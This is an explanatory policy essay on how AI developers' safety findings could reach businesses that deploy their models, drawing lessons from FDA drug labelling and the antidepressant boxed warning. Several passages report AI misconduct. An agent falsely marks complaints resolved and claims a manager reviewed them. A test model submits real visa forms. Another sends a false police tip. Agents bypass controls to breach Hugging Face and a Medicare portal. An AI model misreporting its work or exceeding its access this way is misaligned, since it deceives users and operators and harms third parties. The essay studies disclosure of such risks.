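# How AI developers' safety findings should reach the businesses that deploy their models

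## Developers, deployers and the information that passes between them

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence rent or download a model that another company has trained. The organisation that trains the model and supplies it to others is the developer, and the organisation that uses it in a product, service or internal process is the deployer. Developers test their models before and after release, and sometimes find dangerous behaviour, such as a model lying to the person it is working for or taking actions that nobody asked for. These findings directly affect how a deployer should set up its product. Whether they reach the deployer depends on a mix of voluntary documents, contracts and recent laws.

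### The chain

A furniture retailer, for example, wants a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as talk, and this one can look up orders, change delivery dates and issue refunds. The retailer picks a model from a cloud catalogue, where a cloud provider offers several developers' models and runs them on its own machines. The retailer's engineers write standing instructions for the model, connect it to the order database and the refund system, and add some filters. A shopper then types a complaint into the chat window.

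In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use a customer-service chatbot to argue that each party in such a chain can usually see and control only the components it manages. For the retailer's agent, the division is roughly as follows.

| Party | Controls | Sees | Mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, safety tests, new versions | Training data, test results, problems during development | What deployers build, and for whom |
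| Cloud catalogue | Which models it offers and how it runs them | Which accounts use which model, and how much | How the developer trained the model |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Instructions, data, tools, spending limits, human checks | Its own settings, logs and complaints | Training and internal tests |
| End user (the shopper) | What they type | The replies on the screen | Almost everything else |

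Developers know much more about their models than deployers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations as things developers know and outsiders often do not. But developers also lack some information about how their models are used. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that without a record of which deployers use a model, and in what fields, it is hard to tell whether a harm began in the model, in the deployer's changes to it or in the way people used it. A developer without such a record also doesn't know which deployers to warn about a safety problem.

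The cloud catalogue and the retailer are both intermediaries between the source of a warning and a person at risk. The shopper who loses money to a misbehaving agent will never read the developer's test results, so any protection has to come through the retailer, as a notice on the screen or, more usefully, as a limit on what the agent can do.

### What counts as hazardous behaviour

Hazardous behaviour is something a model does, under stated conditions, that could seriously harm users, the deployer or others. A retailer's AI agent that quotes the wrong delivery date has made an ordinary error. The retailer expects some of these, can count them from complaints, and already has procedures for the same mistakes by human staff. It would be hazardous if the agent, under instructions to close complaints quickly, marked them as resolved without doing anything and told shoppers that a manager had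 reviewed the case. This is partly because the shoppers would stop complaining and the logs would look normal, so the retailer would lose the usual signs of an error.

The words "under stated conditions" matter too, because the retailer needs to know the conditions to act on a finding. If the developer reports that the model "reported unfinished work as finished when its instructions rewarded speed," rather than that it "may deceive users," the retailer can check its own instructions for a line that rewards speed.

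US agencies define one class of hazard, the control incident, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) covers AI agents, which the current administration calls "super intelligence" agents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so an agent that issued refunds beyond its authority could qualify. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

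"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a shopper hides a command in a message and the agent obeys it, the agencies do not treat the agent's conduct as the primary cause of a control incident. The retailer loses the same money either way, but screening messages helps against an attacker and does little about an agent that oversteps on its own.

The official category covers only some hazardous behaviour. For example, an agent could mislead shoppers without exceeding its permissions. The category is also imprecise, because it depends on the word "significant" and the agencies leave the scoring of severity to future work.

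### Why the deployer cannot simply test for it

The retailer should test the agent before releasing it to the public, and testing will catch many ordinary errors. Hazardous behaviour is harder to catch, partly because it can be rare. Suppose the agent fakes a resolution in one conversation out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the retailer would need to test about 30,000 conversations. If the agent handles a million conversations a year, the retailer should expect about a hundred cases.

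Even that arithmetic makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Many hazards have a specific trigger. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model went to the State Department's real website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. A tester whose practice page always loaded could have repeated the exercise indefinitely without discovering this behavior.

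Testing is also expensive, because someone has to build a realistic copy of the refund system, run the conversations and read the results closely enough to notice a false statement. At five minutes each, 30,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours to read. Automated graders reduce the cost, though they need checking too. A developer can spread these costs over all its customers, while deployers testing separately would each pay for much of the same work.

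The retailer also lacks the context to know where to look for problems. It did not watch the model train, and it does not know which problems the developer saw in earlier versions and tried to remove. The next update may also make its test results out of date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six of 13 developers disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for downstream businesses to know what has changed or even which version they are running.

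Full access does not guarantee quick detection either. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. If a developer can take two months to notice what its model did in its own tests, a furniture retailer will not reliably notice such behavior sooner.

Still, the developer's tests are not sufficient. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison to a blended soup, in which it may be impossible to tell which ingredient tastes off, and the fault may lie in the combination. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, the language model drafts a crisis response, and a passing complaint ends as a formal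 report. Testing the language model alone would not predict this outcome. The retailer therefore needs the developer's findings as a starting point for testing its own agent, with its tools and instructions attached.

### The documents that exist now

Developers already publish a good deal of documentation. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes several kinds of document that developers release mostly by choice. A datasheet explains why and how the data behind a model was collected, and for what uses. A model card is a short document about the model itself that covers intended uses, unintended but predictable uses, performance under various conditions, and caveats.

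The term "system card" has changed meaning. NTIA uses it for an account of how a whole system, often several models working together, handles a task step by step. Leading developers now use it for the long report they publish with a new model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A finding about deception is most likely to appear in this report, but its length and technical detail suit researchers and regulators better than a retailer's product team.

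Two other kinds of document are written directly for the deployer. The usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the model. It sets out the retailer's obligations and also protects the developer. Wan and colleagues note that the accompanying terms of use help a developer in court if they state clearly how liability passes between developer, deployer and user. The developer documentation shows the retailer's engineers how to send requests, connect tools and move to a new version, and sometimes which safeguards to add. Of all these documents, it is probably the one the engineers will use most while they build the refund tool.

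There is little agreement on who should read a card. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a model's prospective users in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery mentioned experts and trained members of the community, Mozilla mentioned regulators opening an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce mentioned the average person. Credo AI, a governance software firm, suggested giving downstream application developers and regulators disclosures that the general public would not see. One document can hardly serve all of these readers, and researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards, though important, were failing users and affected people.

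Cards also have no standard form, which adds to the difficulty. NTIA observed that they vary so much in breadth and depth that a reader cannot tell obfuscation from real unknowns. If a system card does not mention false reports of completed work, the retailer cannot tell whether the developer never tested for them, tested and found none, or found some and left them out.

### How much developers disclose

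The most systematic measurement of these practices is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group has published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build the model, the model itself and its downstream use. The latest edition, the third, came out in December 2025.

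| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Seven of the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both 2024 and 2025 had lower scores in 2025.

The drop from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of a collapse in openness than it seems, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, often making them stricter, and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. Following the same nine companies does not solve this, since the stricter test applied to them too. Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, puts the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports at 30%, down from 74% a year earlier, and companies that write their own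 reports tend to score higher. Individual disclosures that disappeared are better evidence of retreat. Meta, for example, set out permitted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 in a technical report, but published no such report for Llama 4.

For a deployer, which information the companies disclosed matters more than their average score. All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, and 12 published evaluations of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. The retailer can therefore always find out which uses the developer prohibits, but can much less often find out what the developer learned about the model's risks and safeguards.

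Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation, which is that capability results help to sell a model while risk results may invite lawsuits. Commercial incentives can also help deployers where business customers have leverage. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. But the index measures only public disclosure. A developer with a low score may brief its largest customers privately, though that would not help a retailer that picked the model from a catalogue.

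### The gap in US law

What developers must disclose became a political question in July 2026, when OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face. Two months later, the Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) wrote in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous or deceptive model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply in specific circumstances. Public companies must report cybersecurity incidents that they judge material to investors, every state requires notice of certain breaches of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. If none of these laws applies, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing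 may have no clear duty to make it public.

The retailer's case falls into this gap. If the developer finds in laboratory tests that the model falsely reports complaints as resolved, no data has leaked and no shopper has yet lost anything. The developer may still owe the retailer, as a paying customer, a private warning, but that depends on contract and liability law.

Actual incidents can also fall outside reporting rules. California has a reporting statute, but officials there said the Hugging Face incident did not meet its threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and the three agencies issued their voluntary practices. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that there was still no federal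 law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts. They describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

Most of this debate is about incidents and about notifying governments and the public, which only partly overlaps with what deployers need. The reporting stage of the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has headings for affected parties, government and the public, but no separate heading for businesses that run the same model. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

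Other fields have faced the same problem for longer, among them medicine, where the prescription drug label carries a manufacturer's findings to doctors. To compare such arrangements it helps to ask the same things of each. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), on models that developers use inside their own companies, asks what information to disclose, where, to whom and how often. A warning also has to change something at the other end, which gives four questions:

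1. What does the source disclose? For the retailer, a useful answer includes the behaviour, its trigger and its frequency.
2. To whom? The finding might go to a regulator, the cloud catalogue, the retailer's engineers or the shopper.
3. In what form? A paragraph deep in a system card and a direct notice to every affected customer can contain the same facts.
4. What does the recipient then do? The retailer might cap refunds, have a person check closed complaints, switch to another model, or leave everything as it was.

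## How the US prescription drug label is regulated

The US prescription drug label is the technical document that accompanies a drug, often dozens of pages long. It is very different from the sticker on the pill bottle. The manufacturer writes it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Its main readers are doctors and other prescribers. Patients mostly get its contents secondhand, although some drugs come with an FDA-approved leaflet for them. The prescriber is therefore an intermediary, roughly like the retailer that offers a developer's model to shoppers.

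### One order for every drug

The federal regulation *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (eCFR) fixes the order of the label. A label opens with a short summary called Highlights, followed by a table of contents and the full text under 17 numbered headings. Contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the drug) are always section 4, warnings and precautions section 5, adverse reactions section 6 and drug interactions section 7. A doctor worried about interactions can turn to section 7 of any label in this format. The format applies to drugs approved since mid-2001. If the manufacturer leaves out a section that does not apply, a note under the table of contents must mention the omission.

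FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) introduced the Highlights and reorganised the label to make it easier to use. The detailed specification is in title 21, section 201.57, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), which limits the summary of a boxed warning, for example, to 20 lines. Each reference to the full text carries a section number, so a reader can go from a one-line summary to the evidence. The Highlights also list recent major changes by month and year, so a doctor who already prescribes the drug can see what is new without rereading the whole label. Each change stays on the list for at least a year.

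### Four levels of risk

A risk can appear at four levels, and the regulation sets a different test for each.

| Level | What belongs there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | Undesirable effects reasonably associated with the drug | Some basis to believe the drug causes them |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious or otherwise clinically significant hazards | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
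| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | Known hazards, not theoretical possibilities |
| Boxed warning | The gravest contraindications and warnings, especially risks of death or serious injury | Ordinarily clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough if there are none |

A risk's place on the label depends on its severity as well as the strength of the evidence. Nausea can be very well documented and still be listed only as an adverse reaction, while a fatal reaction that doctors have seen a few times can go into the warnings. A box mostly repeats, more prominently, a risk that the label already covers in section 4 or 5. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document for manufacturers, gives three usual grounds for a box: the drug can cause a reaction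 grave enough to affect the basic decision to use it, careful use can prevent a serious reaction, or the drug is safe only under restricted distribution.

For AI, the most useful threshold is probably the one for warnings. A manufacturer must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association, and nobody has to have definitely established that the drug is the cause. The guidance lists seven factors to consider:

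- how often people report the event
- whether it is more frequent on the drug than in a trial's control group
- whether higher doses bring more of it
- whether it fits the drug's known pharmacology
- whether the timing fits
- whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts
- whether related drugs cause it

FDA gives no scoring rule or cut-off, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

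A label can warn of a reaction that nobody has seen with the drug if its pharmacology or animal studies make the reaction likely, but the label should acknowledge that the reaction has not yet been observed. FDA distinguishes these anticipated reactions from purely theoretical ones, which have no data behind them and cannot support a contraindication. When a drug has no known contraindications, section 4 must contain the word "None". This is more informative than omitting the subject, as system cards do, but readers still don't learn how thoroughly anyone looked for contraindications.

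Under the guidance, a warning should also describe the reaction and its outcome, estimate its rate, identify who is at higher risk, and explain how to prevent and treat it, as far as these facts are known and matter to the prescribing decision. It should state any uncertainty about these points. FDA advises against "rare" and "infrequent", which have no agreed meaning, and against "use with caution", which doesn't tell the doctor what to do. In section 6, rates from clinical trials normally appear beside the rate for a placebo or another comparator. Without that comparison, a doctor who reads that 4% of patients on a drug got headaches can't tell whether the rate on placebo was 1% or also 4%.

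### Who writes the text and who can change it

The manufacturer proposes a label in its application to sell the drug. FDA must approve that label, and most later changes to its wording, before the manufacturer can use them. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application) lets a manufacturer add or strengthen a warning without waiting for approval if it has newly acquired information that meets the evidence threshold. The manufacturer sends FDA the change and can start using the new label as soon as the agency receives it. FDA reviews the change afterwards.

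The exception does not cover weakening a warning, which still needs prior approval. To prevent speculative warnings, FDA (2008) limited the exception to new information with sufficient evidence of a causal association. The exception also does not cover the Highlights, where nearly every change needs prior approval. A new warning can therefore appear in section 5 for some time before it reaches the Highlights, the summary that a busy doctor is most likely to read.

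FDA can also start the process itself. According to its *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes*, FDA first sends the company a letter stating the change it requires. The company responds with a revised label or a rebuttal, and the procedure includes a 30-day period for discussion.

### Adding a warning: GLP-1 drugs in November 2026

GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy treat type 2 diabetes and obesity. On 9 November 2026, FDA (2026) announced that it was requiring all their makers to add a warning about non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a rare condition that can permanently damage sight in one eye.

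The process began with a study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in July 2024. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026), the study covered patients of neuro-ophthalmologists at one academic institution. Among those with type 2 diabetes, the risk of NAION was about four times as high on semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, as on other kinds of drug. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.6 to 11.3 times, and patients at a specialist eye clinic are not typical of everyone who takes the drug. FDA saw several limitations in the study but thought the question worth pursuing.

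The agency then pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients, because individual trials had few or no cases. It also compared new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of two other types of diabetes drug, SGLT-2 and DPP-4 inhibitors, in its Sentinel network of real-world data.

| Comparison | Cases per 100,000 person-years, GLP-1 | Cases per 100,000 person-years, comparator | Relative risk (95% interval) |
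|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials, against placebo or other glucose-lowering drugs | 6.4 | 3.8 | Not given |
| Sentinel, against SGLT-2 inhibitors | 30–32 | 31 | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| Sentinel, against DPP-4 inhibitors | 30–32 | 26 | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |

The trial figures are based on 15 probable cases, ten in patients on GLP-1 drugs and five in patients on placebo. Taken at face value, they amount to one extra case for roughly every 38,000 people who take the drug for a year. But by a rough calculation from the pooled rates, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the drugs had no effect. In Sentinel, only the comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors showed a statistically significant increase. Animal studies revealed no mechanism, and individual case reports were hard to interpret because diabetes and other conditions common among these patients already raise the risk.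 However, the more rigorous published observational studies consistently found an increase.

This is far from proof, and FDA called the risk "potential". It put the risk in Warnings and Precautions, without a boxed warning, and did not announce a contraindication even for people who have had NAION before. It advised doctors to refer suspected cases to an ophthalmologist, consider stopping the drug if NAION develops, and tell patients to report sudden vision changes immediately.

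The regulation allows a warning before a causal link is established. FDA's warning about a rare eye condition can therefore be proper even if Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, is right that the data "do not establish a cause-and-effect relationship" (ABC News, *FDA orders new warning on GLP-1 drugs over rare eye condition*, 2026). The rules also allow warnings about hazards expected across a class of drugs. Eli Lilly pointed out that FDA had not cited findings specific to Lilly's medicines, but cases of the eye condition had occurred with every GLP-1 drug on the market.

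The update took 28 months from the first study to the requirement, and the numbers were still easy to misreport. A week later, *In Brief* (2026) in The Medical Letter, an independent bulletin for prescribers, printed the Sentinel rates as "32 events", "31 events" and "26 events", without saying that these were per 100,000 person-years.

### Narrowing a box: menopause hormones in 2026

Hormone therapies for menopause had carried a boxed warning about breast cancer since 2003, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Removes Black Box Warning for Breast Cancer and Other Indications* (2026). On 10 November 2025, FDA (2025) proposed that manufacturers remove the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. The companies then had to submit new text, and 29 did so, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*.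 In February 2026, FDA announced that it had approved revised labels for the first six products. Three estradiol patches followed on 30 October, bringing the total to nine, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

Most of the risk information stayed on the labels. FDA kept the cardiovascular and breast cancer warnings in the full text, and RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* notes that it also advised keeping the boxed warning about endometrial cancer on systemic estrogen-only products. Breast cancer is still listed as a contraindication on the label of Bijuva, one of the affected drugs, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). A risk can therefore be removed from the boxed warning and still be listed as a reason certain patients should never take the drug.

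Supporters of removing the boxed warning argued that it frightened patients who could benefit from the drugs. In OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), a doctor describes counselling patients for half an hour, after which the warning frightens them when they pick up the prescription. Critics objected mainly that FDA did not convene its independent advisers to consider the revisions in public. The law firm Manatt's summary, *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, reports that none of the studies cited for the removal was a large randomised trial against placebo.

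The dispute is harder to settle because the regulation sets a threshold for adding a warning but none for removing one. Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, also found no proper rules for removing boxed warnings. They counted nine removals among 225 boxed-warning entries from January 2015 to January 2024. In one, FDA removed the boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin after new trial data suggested the risk was lower than previously thought. AI developers will have to decide when to remove a warning more often, because each new version of a model gives them a reason to declare an old problem fixed.

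### A proposed label for health AI

*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposed a "responsible-use" label for AI in health care, modelled on the drug label. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says the label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. For example, a model trained on records from the Covid-19 pandemic may have learned unusual medical practices, and a model trained in one location tends to perform worse in another.

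The table below pairs the proposal's headings with AI equivalents. The entries on billing and specialist referrals are Ghassemi's examples, and the last two rows extend the idea to hazardous behaviour.

| Heading | On a drug label | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved usage | Conditions the drug treats | Tasks the developer has evaluated, such as suggesting billing codes from clinical notes |
| Unapproved usage | A warning, if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for an unapproved and risky use | Tasks the model could attempt but should not, such as deciding who sees a specialist |
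| Ingredients | Active and inactive ingredients | Training data, with its dates, places and population |
| Completed studies | Clinical trials | Evaluations, with the version and setting |
| Potential side effects | Part of adverse reactions | Known errors in ordinary use, such as overbilling for certain conditions |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious hazards and what to do about them | Hazardous behaviour, its trigger and the safeguards that reduce it |
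| Adverse reactions | Effects seen in trials and after sale | Harmful failures that testers and users have reported |

Some parts of the proposed AI label need work. Side effects and adverse reactions are the same thing on a drug label, so a developer filling in the AI version would have to guess how to tell them apart. Ghassemi also accepts that time and place are less informative for flexible generative models, so the proposal emphasizes approved and unapproved uses. But the list of unapproved uses for a general-purpose model could be endless.

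Ghassemi wants developers and deployers to write the first label together, and someone else to validate it before deployment. Agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services could validate labels in health care, but there is no obvious equivalent for a furniture retailer. Ghassemi also expects the label to help before anyone reads it, because a developer that knows it must disclose its training population may choose that population more carefully. This is plausible, but the proposal is a commentary and does not test the label.

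### Where models differ from drugs

The law keeps a drug's chemistry fixed. A manufacturer needs FDA approval before distributing a drug with a change to its formula or production that could substantially affect safety, and a new active ingredient generally makes it a different drug that needs its own application. The evidence behind a warning therefore stays relevant for years. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model in weeks and offer it under the same name. If a warning about a model took 28 months, as the GLP-1 warning did, many models would be out of service before it appeared.

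Deployers also add their own instructions and tools to a model, whereas pharmacists usually dispense a drug unchanged. Drug use varies too, because patients differ, take other medicines, and receive drugs for unapproved uses. Drug labels address this in their sections on interactions and specific populations. A model's label could have a section on known interactions with tools and instructions, but there are far more combinations, and the developer will have tested few of them.

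Drug labels draw on human trials with control groups under realistic conditions, which AI evaluations often lack. Models are easier to study in another respect, because a developer can run the same conversation 10,000 times with the speed instruction and 10,000 times without it. Ethics boards would not let FDA run an equivalent experiment on people's optic nerves. Causal evidence about a trigger may therefore come faster and more cheaply for a model, although the test may still not resemble a real shop.

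Neither kind of testing finds every safety problem before release. Rajendran and colleagues traced 78% of the new and revised boxed warnings in their sample to post-marketing evidence. The FDA can look for this evidence in its Sentinel system and in voluntary reports from doctors and patients. Ghassemi notes that AI models have no comparable surveillance. A label that a developer writes at release and never revises would omit anything deployers discover later.

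### The parts of the label that carry over

Of the drug label's features, the format carries over most easily to AI models. A fixed order, a short summary with references to the full text, and a dated list of changes are not specific to drugs, and they would help a retailer's engineers compare two models or check what an update changed. These features do not guarantee an overview across labels, however. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, found these warnings on 626 drugs in 250 classes and complained that the information is scattered across individual labels. They also cite evidence that the warnings influence how doctors use drugs and that doctors often fail to follow them.

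The threshold for warnings also suits AI well. If a developer waits to warn deployers until it understands why a model lies about finished work, the model may no longer be on sale by then. Reasonable evidence would be enough for a warning, provided the warning states the uncertainty. The rule for anticipated reactions is useful when a developer has found a behaviour in one model and is about to release a closely related one.

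FDA's advice on content also applies to warnings about AI models. With invented numbers, a warning that the retailer's engineers could act on the same afternoon might read: "In 12 of 4,000 test conversations, version 3.1 marked complaints as resolved without acting on them. In all 12, the model had been given instructions that rewarded speed. This did not happen in 4,000 conversations without such instructions. Remove these instructions, and have a person check a sample of closed complaints."

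Other parts of the drug label need changes to work for AI models. Every finding has to name the model version and the test setup, and the warning should carry over to a new version until the developer has repeated the test. The rule that lets drug manufacturers strengthen a warning before getting approval is worth copying because it gets warnings out quickly. Contraindications are harder to transfer, because a deployer can often make a dangerous use acceptable by limiting the agent's permissions. The developer would have to state which safeguards it assumes.

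AI developers have no equivalent of FDA unless a government creates one. FDA could require the NAION warning even though the maker of the best-known drugs disputed the evidence. An AI developer that writes its own label decides for itself whether the evidence for a warning is reasonable.

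## Antidepressant boxed warnings and the dispute over their effects

In 2005 all US antidepressants began carrying a boxed warning because trials had linked the drugs to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. The FDA hoped doctors would watch young patients more closely. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning instead kept depressed teenagers from getting treatment, and whether some of them died as a result.

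### From advisory to box

Concern first centred on one antidepressant, paroxetine. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) recount in *Duty to Warn* that in May 2003 the UK medicines regulator advised against its use by anyone under 18. That October, the FDA issued a public advisory about antidepressants more generally, based on preliminary data. Possible suicidal events in the trials had been classified inconsistently, so the FDA commissioned specialists at Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing whether each patient had taken a drug or a placebo.

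The analysis behind the boxed warning pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% on placebo, according to Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No patient in these trials died by suicide, but this is limited reassurance because most trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave the rest regular clinical attention.

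The FDA's term "suicidality" covers suicidal thoughts as well as attempts. Pies objects that combining the two obscures the most serious risk, since suicidal thoughts poorly predict who will later attempt or die by suicide. Spielmans and colleagues answer that such thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents, so an increase is worrying in itself. These positions are compatible, because suicidal thoughts could predict later attempts, but only weakly.

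The FDA ordered the boxed warning in October 2004, and it took effect in January 2005 for patients under 18. In 2007 the agency extended it to young adults up to age 24. It stopped there because an analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 participants showed no increased risk above that age and an apparent protective effect from age 65 (Fornaro, Anastasia et al., 2019, *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*). In the 2007 text, the agency also acknowledged that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. The original warning had not mentioned the danger of under-treating depression, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

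### What FDA asked doctors to do

The 2003 advisory reminded prescribers to supervise high-risk patients closely at the start of treatment. A patient guide issued with the boxed warning turned this into a schedule of seven visits for children and teenagers: weekly for the first month, every two weeks for the second, and once at three months.

*Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality* used insurance claims to check whether doctors saw patients more often after the advisory. It covered 27,370 children and 193,151 adults who started antidepressants for a new episode of depression between 1998 and March 2005. Fewer than 5% had the recommended visits before the advisory, and the share did not change afterwards. About 60% of the children met a looser standard of three contacts in three months, and that share did not change either.

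The data end around the time the seven-visit schedule came out, so they mostly measure the response to the general call for supervision. Claims also record how often a doctor saw a patient but not what they talked about. A doctor who started asking about suicidal thoughts at existing appointments would have done much of what FDA wanted without changing these numbers.

Even so, most practices were unlikely to manage seven visits. For more than two decades they had struggled to add even one or two for newly diagnosed patients. FDA also published the schedule without evidence that it protected anyone. The researchers thought some doctors may have diagnosed and treated less depression because they worried about liability if they fell short of the schedule. FDA cannot enforce such a schedule on doctors, but a plaintiff's lawyer could cite it.

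### The 2024 review

Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case against the boxed warning in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*. They found 34 studies of depression and suicide-related outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 that met their design criteria for reducing bias. These 11 used interrupted time series, which compare the level and trend of an outcome before and after an event with a known date. The ranges below come from Halsey's summary, *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* (2024).

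| Outcome | After the warnings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring on FDA's schedule | Under 5% of young patients, unchanged | One study |
| Visits for depression and depression diagnoses | Down 20–45% | Four studies, more than 12 million young people |
| Antidepressant treatment and use | Down 20–50%, mostly after years of growth | Several studies |
| Drug poisonings (a proxy for suicide attempts) and suicide deaths | Up | Three studies |

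Only one study measured monitoring, the outcome that FDA wanted to change, and its figures match those in the insurance-claims study above. Soumerai and colleagues urge caution on this point because research is scarce, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The review therefore has much better evidence that treatment fell than that monitoring failed to improve.

In a 2014 study of 7.5 million patients aged 10 to 64, antidepressant use in the second year after the warning was down 31% among adolescents, 24.3% among young adults and 14.5% among older adults, according to PsychiatryOnline. The warning never applied to older adults, so its effect seems to have spread beyond the patients FDA had in mind. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind) rose 21.7% among adolescents and 33.7% among young adults. Suicide deaths did not change in any age group, but a later study found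 an increase among adolescents and young adults, as Psychiatric News reported in *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020).

Spielmans and colleagues point out that the share of young people taking antidepressants in the 2014 study changed by less than one percentage point. That is compatible with a 31% fall, because few young people took the drugs before the warnings and the study controlled for the earlier upward trend. In a hypothetical case where past growth would have taken the share from 2% to 3% but it reached only 2.1%, use would be 30% below the forecast despite rising by 0.1 percentage points. How much treatment the warnings prevented depends on whether the earlier growth would have continued.

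### The critics' case

Spielmans and colleagues wrote four years before the review, but their objections apply to the kind of study it relies on. Their most damaging objection is to the use of poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Two researchers who had helped to validate this proxy objected to its use in the 2014 study. They put its sensitivity at 40%, so it misses most suicide attempts, and about a third of the US poisonings it counts were not attempts. They also listed five other data sources that showed no rise in attempts or suicides over the period. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia, told Psychiatric News (2014) that the study revealed little about how treatment and self-harm are related.

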